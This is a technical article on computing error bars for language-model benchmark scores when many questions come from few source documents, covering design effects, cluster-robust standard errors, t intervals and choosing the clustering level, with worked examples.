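# Error bars for benchmarks whose questions come from few documents

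## Why questions from the same document give correlated scores

A language-model benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually a plain average, such as the share of questions it answered correctly. Many benchmarks draw several questions from each source, such as twenty reading questions about one article, forty coding tasks from one repository, or maths questions made by filling one template with different numbers. Scores on questions from the same source tend to rise and fall together, which makes the average less precise than the number of questions suggests. Survey statisticians and economists had the same problem with pupils who share a classroom or households that share a village, and they developed error bars that account for it. The theory behind those error bars assumes a large number of sources, but benchmarks often have few.

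### What an error bar on a score measures

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The benchmark score estimates μ, the model's unobserved average score over that whole population. A different draw of questions would have produced a somewhat different estimate, which is why the score needs an error bar.

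The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated draws of questions. For n independent questions it equals σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of a single question's score. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and the accuracy is p, then σ² is p(1 − p). The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the benchmark score. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which applies here because of the central limit theorem. The theorem states that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal for almost any distribution of the individual draws.

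An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but its actual coverage can differ. For a test of the null hypothesis that two models are equally good, the rejection rate is the share of repeated samples in which the test rejects that hypothesis although it is true. At the customary 5% level, this rate should be 5%. If the test rejects whenever the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the rejection rate is one minus the coverage, so an interval with 60% coverage corresponds to a test that reports a non-existent difference in 40% of samples.

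### What the questions on one document share

A cluster is a set of questions that share a source, and G is the number of clusters in the data. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, describe the simplest model of correlation inside a cluster. Carried over to a benchmark, the score on question i of document g differs from μ by

λ·ε_g + ε_gi

Here ε_g is a shock shared by all questions on a document, with variance 1, and λ sets its size. The term ε_gi, with variance ω², is specific to one question. Two questions on the same document share ε_g, so their scores have covariance λ² and correlation λ²/(λ² + ω²), which is the intra-class correlation, ρ. It is also the share of the variance in question scores that lies between documents, so ρ = 0 means that documents do not differ and ρ = 1 means that every question on a document gets the same score.

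In MacKinnon and colleagues' classroom example, ε_g is mainly the quality of the teacher. They consider the model almost certainly too simple, because a teacher does not affect every pupil equally. A dense legal passage likewise lowers performance more on a question about its argument than on one about its date. Giving each question its own λ allows for these differences, but the correlation then varies between pairs of questions, and a single ρ is only an average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that some benchmark passages come with highly redundant questions and others don't.

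The most obvious candidate for ε_g is difficulty. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) computed ρ by repository for 129 publicly posted systems and found a median of 0.034. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, measured by how often the other systems solved each task, the median fell to 0.012. Much of the correlation between tasks from the same repository therefore comes from their similar difficulty.

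A single misreading can have the same effect. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) tests a system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long synthetic conversations. The system reduces each conversation to a list of facts, then answers from the list. This extraction step drops qualifiers. For example, when a speaker remarks that a novel was gripping, the system keeps only that the speaker read it. Every question about a conversation draws on the same list, so anything lost or garbled in extraction can lower the scores on several questions.

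Shared prompts and shared random numbers are a third cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) put the same questions to one model 30 to 100 times and checked whether some questions tended to be right on the same passes. Ali detected no such tendency in 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, but found it in all three runs where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a few-shot prompt (a handful of solved examples placed before the question). One model, Llama-3-8B, was copying the answer letters of the examples. Smaller effects may have gone undetected in the 12 runs, because the test usually missed a common factor that affected only nine questions, which is an ordinary number for one document.

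Still, Ali's result helps to identify the source of the correlation. If a model's answers to fixed questions vary independently from pass to pass, the correlation that matters for the error bar comes mostly from which documents ended up in the benchmark. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers, which Miller recommends for other reasons, reduces the noise in each question's score but leaves the differences between documents unchanged. This lowers the standard error somewhat, but it also raises ρ because the documents now account for a larger share of a smaller variance.

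### The design effect

How much precision does a given ρ cost? Take G documents with m questions each, so that n = Gm, and let every question score have variance σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. The n questions contribute nσ². Each question also has m − 1 companions on its own document, and each of these adds a covariance of ρσ². Questions on other documents add nothing, by assumption. The sum of the scores therefore has variance nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

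Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The standard error and the width of the interval both grow by the square root of the design effect. Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor.

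Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, 25 on each of 8 documents, and a model answers 70% of them correctly. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 64% to 76%. Now suppose ρ, the correlation between scores on questions from the same document, is 0.2. This is a plausible value, at which the model's underlying accuracy varies between documents with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so it could easily be 50% on one document and 90% on another. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 200 questions carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. The standard error is then 7.8 points, and the 95% interval should run from about 55% to 85%. If the average is close to normally distributed, intervals calculated as though the questions were independent would contain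 the true accuracy about 58% of the time instead of 95%.

Writing more questions about the same documents barely helps. The variance of the average splits into two parts,

σ²ρ/G + σ²(1 − ρ)/(Gm)

and only the part on the right shrinks as m grows. In the example, an unlimited supply of questions on the same 8 documents would bring the standard error down from 7.8 points to 7.2 and no further. Spreading the original 200 questions over 40 documents, five on each, would bring it to 4.3.

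Qiu checked this arithmetic on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each of its grade-school maths templates. For the small maths model Qiu tested, ρ between variants of a template was about 0.74. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The textbook design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5 on templates that Qiu had kept out of the estimate of ρ. The prediction was too low because each draw of 100 templates used a large part of the available pool, which made the scores from those draws unusually steady. A version of the formula that accounted for the sampling plan predicted 3.5.

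On the same benchmark, ρ can vary with the system being tested and with how its answers are scored. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. On GSM-Symbolic, it dropped from 0.74 to about 0.28 when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model's raw confidence that a question had no answer was essentially uncorrelated within paragraphs (ρ was estimated at −0.003). After a cut-off turned the same numbers into yes-or-no values, the correlation was 0.064. A ρ measured with another model or scoring rule is therefore a rough guide at best.

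### How much wider the intervals get in practice

The advice to allow for clusters when evaluating language models goes back to Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which estimate the within-cluster correlation from the data and need no value of ρ in advance, for any benchmark whose questions come in related groups. That includes reading tests with several questions per passage and MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in many languages. Using Anthropic models, Miller computed standard errors both ways, in percentage points:

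| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9 for DROP, 1.2 for RACE-H and 3.5 for MGSM. If the clusters were all the same size, these would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The design effect for RACE-H is small partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. Miller also concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, now implements the advice with an option to resample whole clusters instead of single questions when computing an interval.

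Measurements from 2026 fall in the same range. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions on industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. Intervals that treated the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treated the questions as independent, with average half-widths of 4.14 and 1.28 points. With about 44 questions per rule, a factor of 3.2 implies a ρ of a little over 0.2. De Silva and colleagues report a ρ of 0.896, but the directly measured factor of 3.2 is more trustworthy because 0.896 doesn't fit their other numbers. For a model with 75% accuracy, a ρ that high would need accuracies per rule with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the average standard deviation they observed was 0.222.

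The widening can also be small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compared research proposals in 1,200 pairs, six for each of 200 small groups of papers. Resampling the groups instead of the pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Those clusters were small. When clusters are large, MacKinnon and colleagues warn, even very weak correlation can seriously distort the standard error, because the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1. Edogun and colleagues tested their system on 1,985 LoCoMo questions, between 105 and 259 per conversation, and accuracy ranged from 56.4% to 73.2% across the ten conversations. Ten values with that range typically have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, while chance alone would produce about 3.4 with some 200 independent questions per conversation. The ratio suggests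 that the standard error is about 1.6 times the naive one, even though ρ is less than 0.01. This estimate is rough, and ten conversations are too few to determine the ratio precisely. The interval that Edogun and colleagues report for the system's overall accuracy, 61.3% to 65.5%, treats all 1,985 questions as independent.

### Ten documents instead of hundreds

Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. Under Miller's assumptions, the clusters are independent draws, so the central limit theorem requires many clusters for the average to be close to normal, even if there are thousands of questions. Many clusters are also needed to estimate how much clusters differ. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with few clusters, cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small, "sometimes much too small". Qiu repeats the warning for benchmarks.

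Many benchmarks draw their questions from few documents. The three benchmarks used in *DYCP* (2026), a study of long dialogues, contain 10, 11 and 10 dialogues. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 repositories. The development set of SQuAD 2.0 has 11,873 questions on 1,204 paragraphs, but those paragraphs come from only 35 articles. An evaluator who follows Miller's advice on LoCoMo has to use a sample of ten conversations to estimate how much conversations differ.

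## What counts as a cluster, and what the error bar is about

The evaluator needs that estimate only for some claims. A score of 70% can be evidence about the questions in the benchmark, about other questions on the same documents, or about untested documents. The error bar can differ by a factor of five depending on which of these the claim is about.

### Three claims and their error bars

Scores vary for three reasons. Some documents are harder than others, which adds a variance of σ_b². Questions on the same document also differ in difficulty (σ_w²), and a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next (σ_a²). Suppose a claim concerns T documents with N possible questions each, and the benchmark contains a random G of those documents and a random m of the questions on each. If the model answers every question once, the variance of its average score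 is

(1 − G/T) × σ_b²/G + (1 − m/N) × σ_w²/(Gm) + σ_a²/(Gm)

This is a standard formula from survey sampling, and Qiu used a version of it to make the accurate prediction for GSM-Symbolic. The factors 1 − G/T and 1 − m/N are finite-population corrections. They equal zero if the benchmark contains everything the claim is about and approach one if it contains only a tiny part.

In the earlier example of 8 documents with 25 questions each, accuracy is 70% and ρ is 0.2, so differences between documents make up 20% of the total variance of 0.21. Suppose the randomness of the model's answers makes up another 20%, and differences between questions on the same document make up the remaining 60%.

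| Claim about | Variance of the average | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| These exact questions | σ_a²/(Gm) | 1.4 points |
| New questions on the same documents | (σ_w² + σ_a²)/(Gm) | 2.9 points |
| New documents | σ_b²/G + (σ_w² + σ_a²)/(Gm) | 7.8 points |

The naive standard error of 3.2 points is close to correct only for new questions on the same documents. It is far too small for new documents, and more than twice as large as it should be for the exact questions in the benchmark.

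Only the claim about new documents involves σ_b², so having few documents is a problem only for that claim. An evaluator can estimate σ_w² + σ_a² well from the scatter of 200 answers around their document averages, but has only eight document averages from which to estimate σ_b².

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its score on these exact questions has no sampling error. As Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the gap between two models on these exact questions is also fixed, so establishing it doesn't require a hypothesis test.

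*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also gives an example in which the average score is the same on two tasks but the sources of variance differ. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their performance varied more between questions. Benchmark accuracy would therefore have a smaller error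 bar for the tables than for the arguments, and most of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy on the tables would come from the choice of questions.

When questions are grouped by document, an evaluator has to say whether "similar questions" means questions about the same documents or about different ones.

### Clustering follows from the sampling

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster standard errors should depend on how the data arose, in particular on whether researchers sampled whole clusters or single units, and whether they assigned treatments to whole clusters or single units. In their view, correlation within clusters is not enough to decide the question. They consider it a mistake to cluster standard errors whenever doing so makes a noticeable difference, as economists often do.

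Suppose an evaluator wants a model's score on all 9,622 DROP questions but can run only 200, chosen at random. Scores on questions about the same passage are still correlated, but the evaluator sampled questions rather than passages, so the ordinary standard error σ/√n is correct apart from a small finite-population correction. Clustering by passage would widen the interval needlessly. Qiu's results fit this argument. When Qiu drew 40 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, naive intervals contained the score on all 500 tasks about 95% of the time, despite the correlation within repositories.

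Clustering can make error bars much wider than necessary. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of college attendance on earnings from census records of 2.6 million Americans, with 52 clusters (the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia). The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. But the data included every state, so there was no uncertainty about which states were in the sample. A new estimator that took this into account gave a standard error of 0.0035.

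In their framework, q is the share of all clusters that the sample contains (G/T in the formula above). The correct variance is a weighted average of the variance for q = 1, with weight q, and the usual clustered variance, with weight 1 − q, so the clustered variance is right when q is close to zero. For a comparison of two treatments, the part of the variance that comes from sampling clusters also disappears if the effect is the same in every cluster. When two models answer the same questions, documents can therefore differ in difficulty without adding to this part of the variance, as long as the gap between the models is the same on each document.

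The way researchers assign test conditions, such as prompts, can make clustering necessary even when the questions are a random sample. If they use one prompt for half of the documents and another for the rest, all questions on a document share a prompt, so the standard error of the difference between prompts needs to be clustered by document.

However, benchmark documents are seldom a random sample of anything. Nobody drew LoCoMo's ten conversations from a list, so q has no definite value, and, as Abadie and colleagues stress, a sample contains no information about q. Economists usually get around this by treating the clusters as the output of a random process that could have produced others. MacKinnon and colleagues take this "model-based" view in their guide, and Miller's imaginary population of questions is a version of it. This view requires an assumption about the process that nobody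 can check from the sample.

The purpose of a benchmark evaluation can often settle the question. A company that tests a model on the ten manuals its customers use has q = 1 and can ignore σ_b². Most people who cite a public benchmark want to know about other documents, for which q is practically zero. A clustered interval then has the right width provided that new documents differ from the tested ones about as much as the tested ones differ from each other. No standard error accounts for the bias from a skewed selection of documents. For example, when Qiu built small versions of SWE-bench Verified by picking repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, the average score fell 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

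### Passages, documents and publishers

Sources are often nested. Questions belong to passages, passages to documents, and documents to publishers, and scores may be correlated at every level. Clustering by passage allows for correlation between questions on the same passage but assumes there is none between passages of the same document.

That assumption can be costly even if the neglected correlation is tiny. The SQuAD 2.0 development set has about 10 questions per paragraph and 339 per article. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.06 within a paragraph and 0.01 between different paragraphs of an article. If all paragraphs and articles were the same size, the design effect would be

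1 + 8.9 × 0.06 + 329 × 0.01 ≈ 4.8

Clustering by paragraph accounts for a variance inflation of only 1 + 8.9 × 0.06 ≈ 1.5, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.8. Adding more paragraphs from the same 35 articles increases that factor.

Clustering at too coarse a level causes a different problem, because the evaluator must use few clusters to estimate many covariances that are really zero. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues summarise in their guide, this made tests less powerful and also caused some false rejections, especially when clusters were few. They discuss two rules of thumb. One is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level, which they consider dangerous when that level has few clusters. The other is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error, which is safer but may make the intervals wider than necessary.

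Abadie and colleagues' argument suggests that a better starting point is the level at which someone first made a selection. If a benchmark's creators picked 35 articles and then wrote questions on many paragraphs from each, the articles are the clusters. If they first picked three publishers, a claim about publishers in general would rest on three clusters, so it is more sensible to limit the claim to those three publishers and cluster by article.

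The coarser level is easy to overlook. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates, but they are versions, at different difficulty levels, of only 100 original maths questions. Qiu first split the templates at random within each difficulty level, to estimate ρ on one part and check predictions on the other. Of the roughly 35 original questions in the first part, between 28 and 37 were also in the second. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, ρ for single attempts barely changed, but ρ for success within 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Some of that drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the first part.

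### Testing a fine level against a coarse one

Can the data reveal whether passages are a fine enough level? MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, propose a score-variance test for this purpose. For a benchmark average, it works as follows. Subtract the overall average from every question's score to get a residual, and let r_gh be the sum of the residuals for passage h of document g. Leaving aside scaling factors close to one, the difference between the variance estimates under document and passage clustering is proportional to

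θ = Σ_g [(Σ_h r_gh)² − Σ_h r_gh²]

This is the sum of all products of residual totals from different passages of the same document. If a document has three passages with totals of 3, 2 and 4, it contributes 9² − (9 + 4 + 16) = 52. A document whose passages go in different directions, with totals of 3, −2 and −1, contributes 0 − 14 = −14. If passages are independent, such contributions tend to cancel out, and the variance of θ is approximately

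2 Σ_g [(Σ_h r_gh²)² − Σ_h r_gh⁴]

Dividing θ by the square root of this gives a test statistic that is approximately standard normal when there are many documents. A value above 1.645 rejects passage clustering in favour of document clustering at the 5% level.

With few documents, the normal approximation is poor because the statistic has a long right tail. If documents are very similar and each has many passages, its distribution should be close to (χ² − G)/√(2G), where χ² has G degrees of freedom. For five documents, this exceeds 1.645 about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a normal distribution. A bootstrap version of the test largely solves this problem by replacing the normal distribution with a simulated one. To build it, the evaluator repeatedly draws a random sign for each passage, multiplies all of that passage's residuals by it, and recomputes the statistic. In simulations with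 3 to 36 coarse clusters, bootstrap tests of a single coefficient rejected a true hypothesis close to 5% of the time.

The normal approximation and the bootstrap can give very different P values even with many clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues applied the test to a Tennessee experiment on class sizes, with 330 classrooms in 75 schools, using a regression that allowed each school its own average. When they tested classroom against school clustering for the effect of a teacher's aide, the P value was 0.031 with the normal approximation but 0.344 with the bootstrap. For the effect of a small class, the test clearly rejected classroom clustering even with the bootstrap. The right level of clustering can therefore depend on the quantity being estimated, so an evaluator should run the test separately for a model's score and for the difference between two models.

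The bootstrap doesn't increase the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a correlation that exists. In simulations with ten coarse clusters, power rose greatly when the number of fine clusters went from 20 to 40, so two passages per document give the test little information. Power was also lower when clusters differed in size. If an investigator clusters at the fine level whenever the test fails to reject, missed correlations lead to intervals that are too narrow. With 12 coarse clusters and moderate correlation, this procedure produced intervals with lower coverage than always clustering at the coarse level. The loss of coverage was smaller when the test used a 20% significance level instead of 5%.

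MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, recommends using score-variance tests as diagnostics, not as a mechanical rule for choosing the clustering level. With ten documents, a rejection is good evidence against clustering by passage. A failure to reject is weak evidence either way, and the evaluator should still cluster by document if the claim is about new documents.

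### Subjects and difficulty levels are usually not clusters

Questions on the same subject or of similar difficulty also have correlated scores. Qiu tested whether such groups should be treated as clusters, using MATH-500, which has 500 competition maths problems and no source labels. Combining subject and difficulty level gives 35 cells. Qiu first built test sets by taking all the problems from 12 cells, so the mix of subjects and levels changed from one draw to the next. Naive intervals then had a coverage of 0.58. The design effect seemed to explain this well. With a ρ of 0.40 between problems in the same cell, it predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.1, and the measured factor was 2.9. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage to 0.95.

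But when Qiu kept the mix of cells fixed across draws, the naive intervals had a coverage of 0.99. The coverage error had come from the changing mix, and nothing indicated that problems in a cell shared a source. The design effect can fit any grouping that explains some of the variance, so a good fit isn't evidence that the groups are clusters in the relevant sense.

The creators of a new edition of the benchmark would replace the documents but probably keep the same subjects in the same proportions. Subject is then a composition variable, and differences between subjects add nothing to the variance, just as σ_b² drops out when the benchmark contains every document of interest. If subject s has a share w_s of the benchmark and n_s independent questions whose scores have variance σ_s², the variance of the average is Σ_s w_s²σ_s²/n_s. When documents have several questions each, the evaluator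 can cluster by document within each subject.

This matters for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking and called a gap "unresolved" if detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take more questions than the benchmark has. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when the subjects were treated as clusters. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after adjusting for clustering, because the size of the gap varied so much between subjects.

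Both numbers can be right, but for different claims. If a new edition would cover the same 14 subjects, 432 is the relevant number, and the fourth model is almost certainly better on that mix. The clustered figure applies to claims about academic subjects in general, with these 14 as a sample, but few users of the benchmark have such a claim in mind. For scores rather than gaps on the older MMLU benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 72% of the variance to differences between questions within a category and 8% to differences between categories.

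Kotawala's results also changed with the definition of a cluster. Splitting each subject in two left 5 of the 9 gaps unresolved, random groups left 4, and grouping questions into four difficulty levels left all 9. The difficulty levels were quartiles, so each contains a quarter of the questions in any edition. This makes difficulty level a clear case of a composition variable, and the 9 unresolved gaps are not a concern.

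### When models are clusters too

If a claim is about one named model, or about the difference between two, the models are fixed and the questions need to be clustered only by document. But some claims are about models in general. Suppose researchers test whether a longer prompt helps language models by trying it with four models on ten documents. Effects measured on different documents with the same model are correlated, because some models benefit more from long prompts than others. If the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error for the average effect can't fall below 6/√4 = 3 points, however many documents the researchers use.

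Such a claim needs two-way clustering, which allows for correlation between any two scores that share a document or a model. For an average of n scores, let D_g be the sum of all residuals for document g, M_h the sum for model h, and r_gh the sum for model h on document g. The variance estimate is then

(1/n²) × [Σ_g D_g² + Σ_h M_h² − Σ_g Σ_h r_gh²]

The sum over documents includes every pair of scores that shares a document, and the sum over models includes every pair that shares a model. Both sums include the pairs that share a document and a model, so the formula subtracts those pairs once.

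This subtraction can make the estimate negative. Suppose two models score 77% and 67% on one document, and 65% and 71% on another. The average is 70%, and the residuals are 7, −3, −5 and 1. The document sums are 4 and −4, and their squares add up to 32. The model sums are 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 8. The squared residuals add up to 84, so the estimated variance is (32 + 8 − 84)/16 = −2.75, and the standard error doesn't exist. MacKinnon notes that a small positive estimate is worse, because it produces a tiny standard error that looks legitimate.

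MacKinnon's remedy is to calculate the standard error with clustering by document, by model and by both, and to use the largest one that exists. In the example, that is the document-clustered one, √(32/16) ≈ 1.4 points. This avoids absurd results, but an estimate from two documents and two models is still nearly worthless. Two-way clustering needs a reasonable number of clusters in both dimensions, and no formal test yet exists for whether clustering by one dimension would be enough.

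Models can also be clustered. Many of the 129 SWE-bench systems that Qiu analysed share an agent framework or a base model, so they amount to far fewer than 129 independent systems.

When an evaluation covers only a few models, it is usually better to limit the claim to those models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) examines whether language models do worse on GSM-Symbolic's variants than on the original questions. It fits a separate regression for each model, in which every template has its own baseline difficulty, and then corrects for the number of models tested. The conclusions apply only to those models, but they don't depend on estimating the variation between models from a small sample of them. To estimate an average effect across named models, an evaluator can average over the models within each document and then cluster by document alone.

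## Cluster-robust standard errors with few documents

For a claim about new documents, the standard error has to come from the differences between the documents in the benchmark. Let s̄ be the average score over all n questions. A question's residual is its score minus s̄, and r_g is the sum of the residuals on document g. The simplest cluster-robust variance estimate is

V₀ = (1/n²) × Σ_g r_g²

and its square root is the standard error. Like the document term in the two-way formula, V₀ allows for any pattern of correlation within documents but assumes that there is none between them. Each r_g² is a very noisy estimate of the variance of one document's total, and the method relies on this noise averaging out over documents.

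Suppose a benchmark has six documents with 20 questions each, and a model's accuracies on them are 90, 80, 75, 70, 55 and 40%. The model answers 82 of the 120 questions correctly, so s̄ is 68.3%, or 13.67 correct answers per document. The residual totals are 4.33, 2.33, 1.33, 0.33, −2.67 and −5.67, and their squares add up to 65.3. The standard error is therefore √65.3 / 120, or 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if the questions were independent.

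For language-model benchmarks, Miller recommends a formula that differs from V₀ only negligibly, in one term, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With few documents, this interval is too narrow for two reasons.

### Three corrected versions

V₀ is too small on average, because each document pulls s̄ towards its own score and so shrinks its own residuals. Economists use three corrected versions, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV1, CV2 and CV3 in their guide. They define them for regressions in general, but for a plain average the formulas are short. If w_g is document g's share of all the questions, then

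CV1 = G/(G − 1) × (1/n²) × Σ_g r_g²

CV2 = (1/n²) × Σ_g r_g²/(1 − w_g)

CV3 = (G − 1)/G × (1/n²) × Σ_g r_g²/(1 − w_g)²

CV1, by far the most widely used, applies one correction to the whole sum. CV2 corrects each document separately by dividing r_g² by 1 − w_g. This makes CV2 unbiased if all questions are independent and have the same variance, because the expected value of r_g² is then too small by exactly that factor.

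CV3 is a jackknife, which measures how much the result changes when one document is left out. Leaving out document g changes the average by −r_g/(n − m_g), where m_g is the number of questions on that document. CV3 is the sum of the squares of these changes, multiplied by (G − 1)/G. In the example, leaving out each document in turn gives averages of 64, 66, 67, 68, 71 and 74%. Their squared distances from the overall average of 68.3% add up to 65.3. Five sixths of that is 54.4, and its square root gives a standard error of 7.4 points.

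When every document has the same number of questions, w_g is 1/G and 1 − w_g is (G − 1)/G. CV2 then has the factor G/(G − 1), and so does CV3, because (G − 1)/G × [G/(G − 1)]² = G/(G − 1). All three versions are therefore identical, and the choice matters only when documents have different numbers of questions or the evaluator estimates something other than an average.

The common value is also familiar. With m questions per document, r_g equals m(ȳ_g − s̄), where ȳ_g is the average score on document g. Substituting this gives

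CV1 = CV2 = CV3 = Σ_g (ȳ_g − s̄)² / [G(G − 1)] = s²/G

where s is the standard deviation of the document averages. This is the ordinary squared standard error for the mean of G numbers. The individual answers affect it only through the six document averages, so an evaluator could throw away the 120 scores, keep the six averages and get the same standard error.

### The t interval on document averages

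If the document averages are independent draws from one normal distribution, then (s̄ − μ)/(s/√G) follows Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, written t(G − 1). This is a classical result that holds exactly for any number of documents from two upwards. The interval

s̄ ± t* × s/√G

therefore has exactly 95% coverage, where t* is the value that a t(G − 1) variable exceeds in absolute size 5% of the time. For six documents, t* is 2.57. The half-width in the example is 2.57 × 7.4 = 19.0 points, and the interval runs from 49% to 87%.

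| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions treated as independent | 4.2 | 1.96 | 8.3 | 60 to 77% |
| V₀ | 6.7 | 1.96 | 13.2 | 55 to 82% |
| CV1 with the normal multiplier | 7.4 | 1.96 | 14.5 | 54 to 83% |
| CV1 with t(5) | 7.4 | 2.57 | 19.0 | 49 to 87% |

The interval extends 19 points on either side, even with 120 questions, partly because six document averages give only a rough estimate of the spread across documents. Their observed standard deviation is 18 points, but a 95% confidence interval for the true one, assuming normality, runs from about 11 to 44. The multiplier of 2.57 allows for the possibility that these six averages happen to be unusually close together.

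Adding documents narrows the interval by reducing both s/√G and the multiplier. If the standard deviation stayed at 18 points, doubling the number of documents to 12 would give a half-width of 11.5 points. The interval would shrink by a factor of 1.65, rather than the 1.41 expected from the square-root rule alone.

The same method works for the difference between two models. Suppose a second model scores 95, 80, 85, 75, 65 and 50% on the six documents. The paired differences are 5, 0, 10, 5, 10 and 10 points, which average 6.7 and have a standard deviation of 4.1. The standard error is 4.1/√6 ≈ 1.7, and the t(5) interval runs from 2.4 to 11.0 points. Although each model's score is uncertain by many points, the six documents are enough to show that the second model is better, because both models score low on the same documents.

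### Two errors in the common recipe

Using V₀ with 1.96 combines a standard error that is too small with a multiplier that is too small. The bias in V₀ is easy to derive when documents are equal. Let τ² be the variance of a document average, so that the true variance of s̄ is τ²/G. The sum of squares around s̄ is

Σ_g (ȳ_g − s̄)² = Σ_g (ȳ_g − μ)² − G(s̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has expected value Gτ² and the second has expected value τ², which leaves (G − 1)τ². Since V₀ is this sum divided by G², its expected value is (G − 1)/G times the true variance. On average, V₀ is therefore too small by a third with three documents, by a fifth with five and by a tenth with ten. The derivation doesn't assume normality, and it holds for any ρ.

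For independent questions, Miller corrects for the same effect by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The clustered formula has no such correction. If each document had only one question, the clustered formula for the difference between two models would give a slightly smaller standard error than the formula for independent questions, even though the two situations would be identical.

Multiplying V₀ by G/(G − 1) removes the bias, but the standard error is still an estimate. With five documents and normal document averages, there is a 9% chance that the estimate is less than half the true standard error. The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the standard error were known exactly. The t distribution has longer tails than the normal because it accounts for how much the estimated standard error varies from sample to sample.

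For equal documents with normal averages, the coverage of the common recipe is the probability that a t(G − 1) variable lies within ±1.96 × √[(G − 1)/G]. If the evaluator includes the factor G/(G − 1) but keeps the normal multiplier, the limits are ±1.96. The results are as follows:

| Documents | Coverage of V₀ with 1.96 | Coverage of CV1 with 1.96 | Multiplier for 95% coverage with CV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
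| 3 | 74.9% | 81.1% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 6 | 86.6% | 89.3% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 250 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 1.97 |

Using 1.96 as the multiplier lowers coverage more than omitting the factor does. With five documents, including the factor raises coverage by about three percentage points, and replacing 1.96 with 2.78 adds another seven. Both errors are negligible with 250 clusters, the smallest number in Miller's examples. The recipe fails only when evaluators apply it to benchmarks with far fewer documents.

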